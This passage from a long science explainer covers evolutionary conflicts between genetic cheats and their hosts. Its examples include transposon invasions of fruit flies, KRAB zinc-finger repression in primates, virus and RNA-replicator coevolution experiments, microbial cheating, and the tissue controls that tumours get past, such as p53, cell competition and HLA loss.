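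*D. melanogaster* is already silencing some of the newer arrivals. Two strains collected in the United States in 2025 both made piRNAs against *Kuruka*, though only one had a copy in the cluster where biologists expected it. Wild populations probably silence *Spoink* with piRNAs too, but *Spoink, a LTR retrotransposon, invaded D. melanogaster populations in the 1990s* found a copy in a known cluster in only about a third of the strains examined. As in the experiments, cluster insertions seem to be rarer than the simplest form of the trap model requires.

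#### The speed and number of invasions

*Transib1* spread quickly. In 2014, it was present in a few samples from Virginia, France and Ukraine and absent from most others in Europe and North America. By 2016, every population sampled on the two continents had it. At about 15 generations a year, that is about 30 generations, not much longer than the *P*-element took to spread through a laboratory population.

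An element can cross an ocean only in flies, so its appearance in three distant places in the same year suggests that people transported them, perhaps with cargo. The *P*-element spread when there was less air traffic and took several decades to become as widespread. Isolation can protect flies somewhat, since those on Guadeloupe still lacked *Souslik* in 2015, several years after most populations had acquired it. But transport is not the only influence on speed, because *Kuruka* had not reached all of Europe 11 years after it first appeared. *Kuruka* probably multiplies in cells around the germline and has to infect the germline to reach the next generation, which may slow its spread.

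The recent rate of invasion is unlikely to have lasted long unless flies also lose DNA quickly. At a million letters every two centuries, the genome would gain five billion letters in a million years, roughly thirty times its present size. Earlier estimates put the rate at one invasion per species every several hundred thousand years. The 2025 study suggests that human activity raised the rate by helping *D. melanogaster* to colonise the Americas, where it met the *D. willistoni* group. That contact cannot explain the arrival of *Kuruka*, which seems to have come from an African species.

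#### Insertions that kill

Some of these new insertions are lethal. Marion, Focht and colleagues (2026), in *Transposable elements contribute substantially to naturally occurring genetic lethality in Drosophila melanogaster*, examined 555 copies of chromosome 2 from wild flies caught in Durham, North Carolina, between 2018 and 2021. They bred flies to carry two copies of the same wild chromosome, and 47% of the chromosomes killed them before adulthood. Flies with one copy survive, so natural selection removes the lethal mutations slowly while they are rare.

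The researchers traced some of the deaths to single genes and sequenced 41 of the lethal strains. Transposable elements had probably caused many of the mutations, and the two most common were *Transib1* and *Kuruka*, the newest arrivals. In *Nipped-A*, a gene involved in DNA repair, five of six lethal mutations were *Transib1* insertions within the same 1,500-letter stretch.

Marion and colleagues propose that lethal mutations become more common after each invasion, then decline as the flies silence the element and selection removes the insertions, until another element arrives. The prominence of the two newest elements supports the proposed rise, but the flies were collected over less than four years, so they cannot show the decline. Missing chromosome tips and a change to a single DNA letter, rather than transposable elements, caused the damage in two other genes with many lethal mutations.

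### KRAB zinc-finger proteins

Mammals also make piRNAs, but they have a second defence against many of their transposable elements, the KRAB zinc-finger proteins. Each of these proteins binds a specific DNA sequence, often in a transposable element, and usually silences it. The protein binds with a row of zinc fingers, small folded segments that typically contact about three DNA letters each. Bruno (2026) explains in *From Defenders to Hosts* that a protein often has a dozen or more fingers. Twelve could cover about 36 letters, though some fingers may not touch the DNA. The KRAB part of the protein then attracts other proteins that pack the DNA tightly.

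A fly can make piRNAs against an unfamiliar element once a copy lands in a suitable part of the genome, but a KRAB zinc-finger protein usually has to acquire mutations in its fingers before it can bind a new target. Mammals have a few hundred of these proteins on average, and new ones often start as duplicates of old ones.

#### ZNF93 and the missing 129 letters

LINE-1 elements multiply by copying themselves through RNA, and some are still active in humans. The protein ZNF93 repressed an ancestral lineage of them by binding near one end. That lineage then lost 129 DNA letters that contained the binding site, and later LINE-1 families inherited the deletion.

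Fernandes, Zamudio-Hurtado and colleagues (2020), in *The UCSC repeat browser allows discovery and visualization of evolutionary conflict*, traced this deletion by comparing nearly complete LINE-1 copies from humans and six other primates. The deletion appears in the same LINE-1 family in orangutans, gorillas, bonobos, chimpanzees and humans, so it must have occurred in their common ancestor.

A deletion at a binding site could be an accident. To find other deletions that might have helped an element escape, the researchers looked for deletions near KRAB zinc-finger protein binding sites that were followed by an increase in copies carrying them. This pattern is good evidence that losing the site was an advantage, but other changes in the same LINE-1 family could also have helped it multiply.

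#### ZNF91 and elements that still insert

During primate evolution, the structure and sequence of the protein ZNF91 changed in ways that allowed it to bind and repress SVA elements. These elements exist only in apes, including humans, and use LINE-1's machinery to copy themselves.

ZNF91 has not stopped SVA transposons from inserting themselves into new places in the genome. About one in every 60 human births involves a new SVA insertion, according to Horváth, Garza and colleagues (2024), in *Mini-heterochromatin domains constrain the cis-regulatory impact of SVA transposons*. One inherited insertion, in the gene *TAF1*, causes X-linked dystonia parkinsonism, a disease in which nerve cells degenerate. The insertion disrupts the processing of the gene's RNA, and cells make less of the normal product.

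Horváth and colleagues studied this insertion in cells that can develop into nerve cells, grown from patients and their unaffected sons. When they reduced ZNF91, SVA elements throughout the genome lost a chemical mark associated with tightly packed DNA. The elements kept a second mark, DNA methylation, at this stage, although ZNF91 helps establish it on some SVAs earlier in development. When the researchers removed the packing from the disease-causing insertion, *TAF1* worked even less well.

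ZNF91 therefore limits the harm an SVA does after it inserts. These experiments do not show how well the protein prevents new inherited insertions, because those arise in other cells.

### Silencing the wrong gene

A defence that recognises elements by their sequence can also silence the animal's own genes. piRNAs tolerate some mismatches with their targets, which helps them stop a new element that resembles an old one. The same tolerance makes them more likely to match an ordinary gene by mistake.

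Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this danger may explain why silencing seems to need two steps. If a few stray piRNAs were enough to start the ping-pong cycle, a fly could destroy RNA it needs. Requiring a second step would reduce such mistakes but also give real invaders longer to multiply. In the failed *D. erecta* population, the second step never happened. This explanation is speculative because the experiment did not measure mistaken silencing.

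Some transposable elements cause flies' piRNAs to target a gene that the piRNA pathway requires. *TART*, an element at the ends of *D. melanogaster* chromosomes, has picked up part of the gene *nxf2*, which helps piRNAs silence DNA in the nucleus. Flies make many piRNAs from *TART*, and some can reduce the activity of *nxf2*. The part of *nxf2* that resembles *TART* has been evolving rapidly, probably because changes there reduce the match. *Convergence and conflict among telomere-specialized transposons across 60 million years of Drosophilid evolution* (2026) reports that elements of this kind have repeatedly captured pieces of their hosts' genes.

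KRAB zinc-finger proteins pose a related risk if the silencing of an element spreads to neighbouring DNA. In the patients' cells, DNA methylation covered the SVA insertion in *TAF1* but did not appear to spread beyond it. The start of the gene, about 74,000 letters away, was unaffected. Such precision would limit the harm done by silencing, but this is only one insertion.

In Scott and West's terms, any harm from mistaken silencing would be part of c_sup, the fitness lost through suppression. A broader defence against transposable elements can reduce fitness overall if it disables enough useful genes.

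### Whether the history is an arms race

Biologists often describe the history of transposable elements and the defences against them as an arms race, as in the title of the 2025 review *Transposon-host arms race*. ZNF93 and LINE-1 fit the strict sense of the term for one step, because a deletion in LINE-1 removed the target of ZNF93, an existing defence. ZNF91 is an example of a step by the host, against a different element. Bruno notes that in some cases a protein able to recognise an escaped variant evolved later, which would add another round.

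The recent fly invasions fit the idea of an arms race less well. No element in the table is known to have spread by evolving to evade piRNAs that already targeted it. Each came from another species and succeeded because *D. melanogaster* had little that could recognise it. During the *D. simulans* experiment, the *P*-element's sequence hardly changed, apart from deletions that made some copies defective, and the flies used a defence they already had. Cycles of invasion and silencing can therefore continue without either side becoming stronger.

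#### Repressors that outlast their targets

Selection has preserved many KRAB zinc-finger proteins that bind elements no longer able to move. If these proteins served only to stop movement, mutations should gradually disable them. Bruno suggests that they remain useful because immobile elements can still affect the activity of nearby genes. The SVA insertion in *TAF1* shows how this could happen, since it harms the gene without moving again.

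A protein may therefore have originated in an arms race but persisted for another reason, so its present target alone does not show that a conflict is still going on.

#### Defenders and elements that multiply together

Much of the broader evidence for an arms race in mammals comes from timing. Young KRAB zinc-finger proteins tend to bind young endogenous retroviruses, which are transposable elements descended from viruses that infected the germline. Across vertebrates, species with more elements of this general type also tend to have more zinc-finger genes. Repeated invasions that selected for new suppressors would produce both patterns.

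Bruno proposes an additional "arm-in-arm" explanation. Young KRAB zinc-finger genes often lie in repetitive clusters that also contain many young endogenous retroviruses. Repeated sequences make a chromosome more likely to exchange or copy the wrong segment, and one such error can duplicate a zinc-finger gene together with a nearby retrovirus. Their numbers would then rise together even if neither had adapted to the other.

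Most of the evidence for this proposal comes from mice. In primates, the main wave of retroviruses came earlier, and some clusters of defender genes expanded afterwards. The proposal also does not explain why a protein binds a particular element, or why LINE-1 lost the site that ZNF93 bound. It weakens the evidence for an arms race from matching numbers and ages of elements and defender genes, but not the evidence from individual cases.

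#### Elements that become useful

Some transposable elements have become useful to the animals that carry them. Mammals need proteins called syncytins to form a placenta, and these proteins come from endogenous retroviruses. Silencing may have helped such changes happen, because a harmful element that is silenced can remain in the genome long enough for part of it to acquire a function.

Usefulness does not always end the conflict, however. Most fruit flies rely on transposable elements to rebuild the ends of their chromosomes, which would otherwise shorten as cells divide. The 2026 survey of these elements found 396 families in 109 species of fruit flies and close relatives. They had moved between species about 63% more often than related elements that do not specialise in chromosome ends, whereas the family tree of simple partners should largely match that of their hosts. Flies have also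 lost these elements completely at least ten times, so they can survive without the partnership. Together with the captured host genes, this suggests that an element can do necessary work and still spread selfishly.

#### Silencing and giant genomes

*Transposable Elements*, a review of silencing in vertebrates, describes work by Wang and colleagues on 15 species with giant genomes. Silencing was active in shrinking genomes and reduced in growing ones, which seemed to support the idea that silencing largely determines how much transposable DNA a species accumulates. But these data compare the activity of silencing genes in different species, so they cannot show that weak silencing caused any genome to grow.

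Genome size also depends on chance and on how quickly a species loses DNA. A species could silence its elements well and still keep a huge genome if most of the copies date from old invasions and deletions remove them slowly.

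## Laboratory experiments in which cheats and resisters evolve together

When the *P*-element invaded laboratory populations of flies, the flies' defence changed but the element's sequence hardly did. Researchers who want to watch both sides adapt need a cheat and a victim that multiply quickly. Viruses suit this work well, and most RNA viruses produce their own cheats.

### Viruses and their defective particles

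An RNA virus sometimes leaves out essential genes when it copies its genome. A particle with such a shortened genome is called a defective interfering particle. It cannot multiply alone, but in a cell that also contains the full virus, the shortened genome uses the full virus's proteins to copy and package itself. This leaves fewer proteins for the full virus, which then produces fewer offspring.

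Defective particles thrive when researchers transfer undiluted fluid from one infected culture to the next, because most cells then receive both defective particles and full virus. The defective particles increase until little full virus is left to copy them. Their numbers then fall and the virus recovers. These cycles can occur without either side evolving.

In 1987, DePolo and colleagues also reported evolution in a long series of undiluted transfers of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. They froze virus from different transfers and later tested each sample against a single stock of defective particles from transfer 200, measuring how many particles were needed to suppress the virus by a given amount. Muthupandiyan and Yin (2026) replotted the results in *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles*. Resistance rose and fell repeatedly,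 and at its peaks the virus could withstand about 100,000 times as many particles as the most sensitive virus in the series.

The virus resisted particles from its recent past but was sensitive to much older ones and to those that appeared later. In a simple escalating race, resistance to old particles would have lasted. The virus also kept accumulating mutations, so it did not return to an earlier state when its resistance fell. This looks more like the chase that Brockhurst and colleagues describe than like fluctuating selection.

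The resistance came from mutations in the polymerase, the enzyme that copies the viral genome. The altered enzyme still copied the full genome but bound poorly to the existing defective genomes. New variants of the defective particles then became common. According to the 2022 review *Virus-like Particles*, this cycle occurred several times over hundreds of transfers.

Researchers have also found resistance in other viruses, including rabies, but not in influenza. *Defective interfering influenza virus confers only short-lived protection against influenza virus disease* describes a test in mice that lacked normal immunity. Virus taken from their lungs after 16 days was no more resistant to the defective particles than the original virus. The study suggests that resistance might require mutations in all eight of influenza's genome segments. Sixteen days may also have been too short for resistance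 to evolve.

The influenza particles themselves do evolve. Pelz, Rüdiger and colleagues (2021) followed many defective genomes competing in one long-running culture in *Semi-continuous Propagation of Influenza A Virus and Its Defective Interfering Particles*. Muthupandiyan and Yin report that the genomes that interfered most with the virus won. Scott and West's distorters similarly became stronger because each competed mainly with other distorters.

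#### When escape is worth its price

Muthupandiyan and Yin also modelled how the viruses and particles evolve together. Each virus and each particle has two traits, and a particle interferes most with viruses whose traits resemble its own. A virus can escape interference by changing its traits, but it multiplies more slowly the further those traits move from their best values.

In 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen settings, roughly 70% ended in steady coexistence and 25% in a chase. In most of the rest, either the particles or both the particles and the virus died out. These shares depend on the range of settings, but the effect of how much the virus was slowed by changing its traits to escape is clearer. When the slowdown was large, the virus's traits stayed near their best values and the particles kept it suppressed. When it was small, the virus escaped and the particles followed.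 The polymerase mutations in vesicular stomatitis virus seem to have done little harm to the virus, which fits the second case.

The model reproduces the pattern of the 1987 results better than their magnitude. Resistance in the simulations changed by a factor of 10 to 50, far less than the factor of 100,000 in the 1987 results. Muthupandiyan and Yin attribute the difference mainly to the model having only two traits, which limits how far the virus and particle can diverge.

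### An arms race between RNA molecules

The most detailed record of a two-sided race comes from a system without living cells. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that started with an RNA about 2,040 letters long that encodes part of the enzyme that copies it. The researchers put this "host" RNA into water droplets in oil, together with the bacterial machinery for making proteins. After every five hours of copying, they replaced four-fifths of the droplets with fresh ones and stirred the mixture so that droplets merged and split.

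Within two rounds, a cheat appeared, a piece of the host RNA only about 200 letters long that had lost the enzyme gene. The host's enzyme copied the cheat much faster than it copied the host. By round 43, mutations in the enzyme had made the host partly resistant, and the cheat had shown no counter-adaptation.

The researchers then ran the same line for another 77 rounds, and two longer cheats appeared. To test whether each side had adapted to the other, they mixed pairs of host and cheat in equal amounts and let them copy for three hours. The table shows the factor by which each cheat multiplied.

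| Host RNA | First cheat (round 13) | Second cheat (round 99) | Third cheat (round 115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 200 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Round 99 | Almost none | About 20 | Almost none |
| Round 115 | Not tested | Less than 2 | About 20 |

Since each round diluted the droplets fivefold, an RNA had to multiply about fivefold per round to persist. By that rough standard, each cheat could persist with the host of its own time but not with the next host in the table. The later cheats were also much milder. The first almost completely stopped the original host from multiplying, whereas the host from round 99 multiplied about 1,000-fold alongside the second cheat.

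The longer cheats, the second and third, probably succeeded because they retained part of a binding site that the first cheat lacked. As the host became resistant, its enzyme seems to have become more selective, preferring RNA with this site. Each longer cheat arose from an already resistant host that lost part of its enzyme gene, rather than from the first cheat, so it began with sequences that the new enzyme recognised.

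The hosts from rounds 99 and 115 also belonged to different branches rather than a single improving line, and they shared only three of their common mutations. When the second cheat became common, another branch replaced the one it exploited. Nobody tested the last host against the first cheat, so the table cannot show whether resistance accumulated.

The experiment had no parallel line without cheats. The nearest comparison is an earlier experiment in which the host seldom encountered cheats. In that experiment, the host evolved in one direction and its evolution soon slowed, which suggests that cheats drove the diversification in the later one.

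#### From arms race to coexistence

Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued the line to round 240. Three host lineages and two cheat lineages coexisted through roughly the last 50 rounds, with much smaller swings in frequency than before. Two other lines that branched off at about round 75 also ended with several hosts and cheats coexisting, although they had acquired different mutations.

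One cheat in the main line was a specialist that could use the enzyme of only one host. The other was a generalist that could use the enzymes of all three, but less efficiently. In simulations based on the measured copying rates, removing the specialist allowed the host it exploited to displace another host. Removing the generalist allowed another host to displace the specialist's host, and the specialist then disappeared too. Cheating therefore helped to keep several hosts in the population.

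This account is incomplete. When the researchers restarted the experiment with one purified RNA from each of the five lineages, one host soon disappeared, although its lineage had persisted in the original experiment. The other four RNAs persisted for at least 22 rounds. An RNA that the researchers had not isolated may have supported the missing host.

### Resistance in amoebae and bacteria

Experiments on social microbes have mostly followed one side of the arms race. When the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* starves, its cells gather into a fruiting body in which some form a stalk and others become spores. A cheat places more than its share of cells among the spores. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* describes a genetic screen that found more than 100 genes whose loss was predicted to cause cheating. Mutants in two of these genes, *chtB* and *chtC*, cheat in mixtures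 but build normal fruiting bodies alone, with no obvious loss of fitness.

Khare and colleagues showed in 2009 that cheating among amoebae can select for resistance. They exposed randomly mutated amoebae to a cheat and recovered resistant strains. These strains did not necessarily exploit other amoebae, so resistance need not be a new form of cheating.

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* also forms fruiting bodies when it starves. Mutants in *csgA*, a gene for signalling between cells, depend on normal cells to make spores, yet produce more than their share of them. In 2011, Manhes and Velicer let normal bacteria evolve while repeatedly exposing them to a cheat that was not allowed to evolve. Some of the bacteria began to police the cheat, perhaps by releasing an inhibitory substance, but *The Limits of Our Explanation* notes that the mechanism is unknown. This design can reveal resistance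 to a cheat, but not how the cheat would evolve in response.

#### Resistance without cheats

Bacteria can also become harder to exploit without exposure to cheats. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* tested a *csgA* cheat against bacteria from nine populations that had evolved in rich food, where they never formed fruiting bodies, and had each acquired at most 20 mutations. The cheat lost its advantage against some of them, although for most the difference from their ancestor was not statistically significant.

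Exploitation can also arise by accident. Nair, Fiegna and Velicer (2018), in *Indirect evolution of social fitness inequalities and facultative social exploitation*, found exploitation between *Myxococcus* lines that had evolved separately without selection on spore formation. An experiment on resistance therefore needs control lines that evolve without the cheat for just as long. *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution* describes a design in which bacteria evolve with cheats, harmless cooperators or hostile strains, which can separate the effect of cheating from the effect of having any partner.

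Claims that cooperators police cheats need a direct test of whether the supposed punishment harms the cheats. In *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019) found that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cheats grew equally well beside cooperators that made cyanide and cooperators that could not. The cheats also survived added cyanide as well as normal bacteria did. Earlier work had suggested that cooperators poison cheats with cyanide, and *The Limits of Our Explanation* still cites this as an example of policing.

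### When cheating destroys what it depends on

If resistance does not arise in time, a cheat can spread until too few victims are left, as *Myxococcus* cheats have in several laboratory experiments. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, published in 2024, notes that their rapid spread sometimes caused large population crashes and even extinction. A group of mostly cheats produces few spores, so few cells survive starvation.

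Virus cultures can fail in a similar way. For *Population dynamics of an RNA virus and its defective interfering particles*, researchers started each new culture with a fixed number of viruses per cell, between 0.1 and 100. They stopped a culture when it no longer yielded enough virus for the next transfer. A few surviving viruses might still have recovered, so stopping a culture did not prove that the virus had gone extinct.

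In *Dictyostelium*, some lines that evolved among unrelated cells lost the ability to form fruiting bodies, so they need other amoebae to build a stalk. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks* (2024) reports that fruiting bodies containing one such cheat had shorter stalks, even when cooperative partners were available. If shorter stalks spread spores less well, this harm could limit the cheat's frequency even without resistance, as happens with some meiotic drivers. The experiment used one wild strain and one of its cheating descendants, and it did not measure how well spores spread in nature.

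Cheating viruses can face a related limit. *Microbe Profile*, a 2024 account of a virus that infects bacteria, describes populations in which several viruses often entered the same cell. Selection favoured viruses that exploited the others inside the cell, but the changes that helped them do this also made them worse at exploiting the bacterium.

A cheat can also evolve to stop depending on the cooperators it exploits. Fiegna and colleagues reported in 2006 that a *Myxococcus* cheat that could not form spores properly on its own regained this ability through a single mutation. The new strain outcompeted both the original cooperator and the cheat, and the cheat could not exploit it.

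### How often the cheat replies

Only two of these systems, vesicular stomatitis virus and the droplet RNA, show resistance followed by escape. The direct tests of escape come from one series of virus transfers and one line of RNA, which are too few to show how often cheats escape.

Both systems may also make escape unusually easy, because the victim keeps producing new cheats by losing part of its own genome, and a cheat that comes from a resistant victim can inherit the sequences needed to exploit it. Most meiotic drivers have no such supply of replacements, although families such as *wtf* come close. Escape from a suppressor could therefore take much longer in animals than in these cultures.

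The length of an experiment can change its apparent outcome. After 43 rounds, the RNA host seemed to be winning. The cheats' counter-adaptations appeared only later, and stable coexistence came later still. Similarly, when Muthupandiyan and Yin doubled the running time of their simulations, 23% of the apparent chases settled into coexistence.

A short experiment is even less informative when the necessary mutation is rare, as it probably was for the butterflies infected with male-killing bacteria. If a laboratory line shows no resistance or escape after 50 generations, the experiment may have ended before the right mutation arose.

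## How tissues control their cells and how tumours get past each control

A mutation that lets a cheat escape has far more chances to arise in a human body than in a flask. By the time a tumour is visible on a scan, it usually contains hundreds of millions of cells, and the cells it came from may have divided for decades in tissue that looked normal. Yet most cells with cancer-causing mutations never become tumours, because several controls stop them.

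### Five forms of cooperation

*Cancer across the tree of life* lists five ways the cells of a complex body cooperate and describes how cancer disrupts each one.

| Form of cooperation | Normal cells | Tumour cells |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Divide only when and where the body needs new cells | Keep dividing |
| Controlled death | Kill themselves when infected, damaged or surplus | Survive |
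| Division of labour | Specialise in one job | Stay unspecialised or stop doing their job |
| Resource sharing | Live on a shared supply of oxygen and nutrients | Attract extra blood vessels and use nutrients wastefully |
| Care of the shared environment | Maintain the protein scaffold around them | Break down the scaffold and spread through it |

The review found disorganised masses of unspecialised cells in every form of multicellular life. Doctors grade tumours by how specialised their cells still look, but the best-known list of cancer's hallmarks left out the loss of specialisation.

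How tissues renew themselves may explain why loss of specialisation is so common. In the gut and skin, a few stem cells divide in sheltered places, and their descendants specialise, work for a while and fall away. Salzet (2026) points out in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* that this limits the number of long-lived cells that can accumulate dangerous mutations. Most mutations leave the body with the cells that carry them. A mutation that stops a cell from specialising can keep that cell, and any other mutations it carries, in the tissue.

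Tumour cells can also exploit one another. Some release VEGF, a protein that attracts blood vessels, and neighbours that make none still get the extra oxygen. Enzymes that dissolve the scaffold can likewise help every cell nearby, and they also let cells cross the basement membrane, the thin sheet of protein beneath a lining tissue. The review counts a growth as cancer only once it has crossed this membrane or spread elsewhere in the body.

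### p53, a check inside the cell

A cell with damaged DNA can stop dividing or kill itself, and the protein p53 is one of the main triggers for both. In a healthy cell, the protein MDM2 marks p53 for destruction soon after it is made, so p53 levels stay low. DNA damage activates enzymes that alter p53 and weaken its binding to MDM2. As p53 accumulates, it attaches to DNA and switches on genes, including the one for p21, a protein that blocks the enzymes driving the cell towards division. This pause gives the cell time to repair its DNA. If the damage is severe, p53 can switch on genes that make the cell destroy itself, or the cell may stop dividing permanently.

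A cell without working p53 can keep dividing with damaged DNA and pass the damage on. Its descendants acquire mutations faster, so one of them is more likely to get past the other controls.

People have two copies of *TP53*, the gene for p53, but a mutation in one can also stop the other copy's protein from working, because p53 proteins work in groups of four and some altered versions disable the groups they join. *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis* (2022) reports that when researchers switched on one such version in single cells of the mouse oesophagus, the mutant clones spread but the tissue kept its normal structure. Cells that also lost their remaining normal copy became genetically unstable, and some grew into giant cells with abnormal numbers of chromosomes.

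The p53 mutation did not start tumours in the mice, so losing this check seems to remove an obstacle to cancer rather than cause it by itself. Human tumours in this tissue nearly always have to remove that obstacle. Almost all squamous cancers of the oesophagus, which develop from its flat lining cells, have defects in both copies of *TP53*.

A tumour can also disable p53 without changing the gene that encodes it. In a leukaemia-like cancer of clams and other shellfish, another protein traps p53 outside the nucleus, where it cannot reach the DNA.

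### Cell competition

Neighbouring cells also control each other through cell competition, in which fitter cells actively eliminate less fit ones. Biologists discovered it in 1975 in fruit flies with only one working copy of a gene for the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. These flies develop slowly but have normal organs. But when normal cells surround a patch of these slow-growing cells, the patch disappears.

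The same process can remove potential tumours. The fly gene *scribble*, or *scrib*, helps cells in a sheet keep their top and bottom distinct. According to *Tumour–host interactions in Drosophila* (Teles‐Reis and Rusten, 2026), a tissue can grow into a large tumour if all its cells lack *scrib*, but normal neighbours eliminate a mutant clone that they surround. *Epithelial cell competition is promoted by signaling from immune cells* (Zhu, Wunderlich and Lander, 2025) notes that large, continuous areas of cells without *scrib* grow uncontrollably. Most cells in a large area touch only other mutants, so a clone that grows quickly enough at first might escape elimination.

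The killing depends on signals at the boundary between the two kinds of cell. A protein called Sas on the normal cells attaches to a receptor on the *scrib* cells and weakens a growth signal inside them, and the *scrib* cells then die (Cong and Cagan, 2024, *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals*). Without Sas, the growth signal stays strong and combines with a stress signal, JNK, to make the *scrib* cells overgrow. JNK can also trigger cell death, so its effect depends on which other signals are active.

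Fly immune cells help with the killing. Biologists already knew that these cells release a protein needed to eliminate *scrib* cells, but thought that in ordinary cell competition they mainly cleared away the dead. Zhu and colleagues tested this using *Myc*, a gene that increases protein production. Clones with two extra copies of *Myc* normally covered about twice the area of sister clones with none. When the researchers killed the flies' immune cells, this advantage disappeared.

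#### How losers become winners

A second mutation can save a cell that its neighbours would otherwise eliminate. If a *scrib* cell also has an overactive version of the growth gene *Ras*, its descendants overgrow and invade other tissue. Extra *Myc* or Notch activity can also protect *scrib* cells. *scrib* cells can also escape without another mutation of their own. In flies with too much insulin, they make more protein and overgrow. The diabetes drug metformin suppresses these tumours.

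Mammals have similar controls. In the mouse pancreas, normal cells push out neighbours that have an overactive *KRAS*, a mammalian relative of the fly's *Ras* gene. This depends on EPHA2, a receptor that is more abundant on the mutant cells. Without EPHA2, the mutant cells stay in the tissue and are more likely to form precancerous growths.

#### Tumours that eliminate normal cells

Cell competition favours whichever cells are fitter, so it can also help a tumour. Losing *APC*, a gene that restrains growth, is a common early step towards human bowel cancer. In *Cell Competition Drives the Growth of Intestinal Adenomas in Drosophila*, Suijkerbuijk, Kolahgar and colleagues (2016) created clones of cells without working *APC* genes in the guts of adult flies. The clones grew into benign tumours, and dying cells were about four times as concentrated around them. Clones of normal cells in the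 same guts reached only about a quarter of their expected size.

The tumours needed this killing to grow. When the researchers blocked cell death throughout the gut, normal clones recovered and the *APC*-mutant clones grew no larger than normal ones. Blocking cell death only in the normal tissue restrained the tumours about as much, but blocking it only in the mutant cells had no effect.

Another experiment tested whether the tumours' advantage depended on how they differed from their neighbours. The mutant cells had unusually high activity of Yorkie, a protein that promotes growth. The researchers gave every cell in the gut one fewer copy of a gene that restrains Yorkie, which should have slightly raised Yorkie activity everywhere. The tumours grew much less, although this change would normally be expected to help them. Normal clones recovered, apparently because they were no longer at a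 disadvantage.

*APC*-mutant cells also displace normal cells in the mammalian gut. They can do this by making neighbouring stem cells specialise, which removes those cells from the competition without killing them.

### Mutant clones in normal tissue

Human tissue contains many clones that have outcompeted their neighbours. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how cells in tissues such as the oesophageal lining accumulate mutations with age. Some mutations give a cell a competitive advantage, and its clone can spread through structurally normal tissue before any obvious precancerous growth appears. Few people develop cancer in these tissues, so most of these clones must be fairly harmless.

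Clones that have lost both copies of *NOTCH1* dominate the normal human oesophagus. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* uses mice to explain how this can happen. Losing one copy of the gene gives a cell an advantage, and losing the other increases it. Mutant cells at the edge of a clone make neighbouring normal cells specialise and leave the bottom layer, where cells divide, and the mutants fill the space. Once they have taken over an area, they behave almost normally again.

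Cells can even take over a whole tissue without causing harm. *Cell competition* describes mice in which cells with blocked Notch signalling replaced the whole oesophageal lining. The lining became more crowded, but at least a year later the mice were healthy and had no oesophageal tumours.

#### Clones that remove early tumours

Some mutant clones may protect the tissue by outcompeting early tumours. In *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours* (2021), Colom, Herms and colleagues gave mice a chemical that causes mutations, which produced many microscopic tumours in the oesophagus, surrounded by a patchwork of mutant clones. Most of the tumours soon disappeared. They found no sign that the tumour cells were dying, dividing less or under attack by the immune system.

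The tumours could have disappeared by chance. When a cell in the lining divides, both daughters may keep dividing, both may specialise, or one may do each. A very small tumour can therefore vanish if all its cells happen to specialise. A model of this process fitted the decline in tumour numbers, so the researchers had to change the surrounding clones to find out whether they affected tumour loss.

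The researchers first introduced highly competitive clones with blocked Notch signalling. The more of the lining these clones covered, the more tumours disappeared, and tumour numbers fell only in the areas the clones occupied. In another experiment, the researchers blocked Notch signalling in every cell by giving mice a drug from day 10 to day 24 after the chemical treatment. This removed the advantage of the Notch-mutant clones, and more tumours survived. The drug also acted on the tumours, so the first experiment is clearer evidence that neighbouring clones remove them.

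Tumours that resist displacement should become more common among the survivors. Suppose a share *R* of tumours is resistant at the start and a sensitive tumour has a probability *p* of surviving the clones around it. If other causes of loss affect both kinds equally, the resistant share of the survivors will be

*R* ÷ (*R* + (1 − *R*)*p*).

If 5% of tumours are resistant and the clones remove 90% of the rest, resistant tumours will make up about a third of the survivors. In the mice, tumours with mutations in *Notch1* or *Atp2a2* made up a larger share after a year than after ten days, as the model predicts. Competition among cells inside each tumour could also have contributed.

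A mutation that helps a tumour survive among other clones may not help it grow. *Notch1* mutations slow tumour growth in mice, which could explain why *NOTCH1* mutations are less common in human oesophageal tumours than in the normal lining. Competition with other clones also limits the spread of p53-mutant cells. Clones that displace normal cells can therefore limit more dangerous ones, much as shortened *P*-elements probably stopped full-length ones in one population of flies.

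These experiments used mice with very many mutations. According to ecancer's *Mutated cells drive out early tumours from the oesophagus*, researchers still need to find out whether the same happens in human tissue.

### HLA loss and escape from T cells

A tumour that survives among neighbouring cells may still be vulnerable to T cells, immune cells that can kill infected or abnormal cells. HLA molecules display fragments of a cell's proteins on its surface, where T cells can detect them. A mutation can change a protein so that one of these fragments looks foreign. A T cell that recognises such a fragment, called a neoantigen, can kill the cell.

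The most important HLA molecules here come from three genes. Each person inherits one copy of each gene from each parent, so they have up to six versions, which display different fragments. A tumour cell that loses one parent's copies no longer displays the neoantigens that only those versions could carry. The other parent's copies probably still protect it from natural killer cells, which attack cells without HLA.

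Biologists had struggled to measure this loss because HLA genes vary so much that standard methods fail to match them to the reference human genome. McGranahan, Rosenthal and colleagues wrote software that instead compares each tumour with the patient's own HLA genes (*Allele-Specific HLA Loss and Immune Escape in Lung Cancer Evolution*, 2017). They found that 36 of 90 lung tumours (40%) had lost at least one version of an HLA gene. In 22 of the 34 cases where they could tell how much of the tumour was affected, the loss was confined to part of it.

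#### Why the losses point to selection

Lung tumours lose many pieces of chromosomes, so some HLA losses must be accidental. A loss confined to part of a tumour probably happened late, but a harmless late mutation would show the same pattern. Several other findings make accident an unlikely explanation for all the losses:

- Relatively small deletions covering the HLA genes were more common than expected from how often each tumour lost DNA elsewhere. Losses of most or all of a chromosome arm were not.
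- In four tumours, HLA loss occurred separately on different branches of the tumour's family tree, and in every case the branches lost the same versions.
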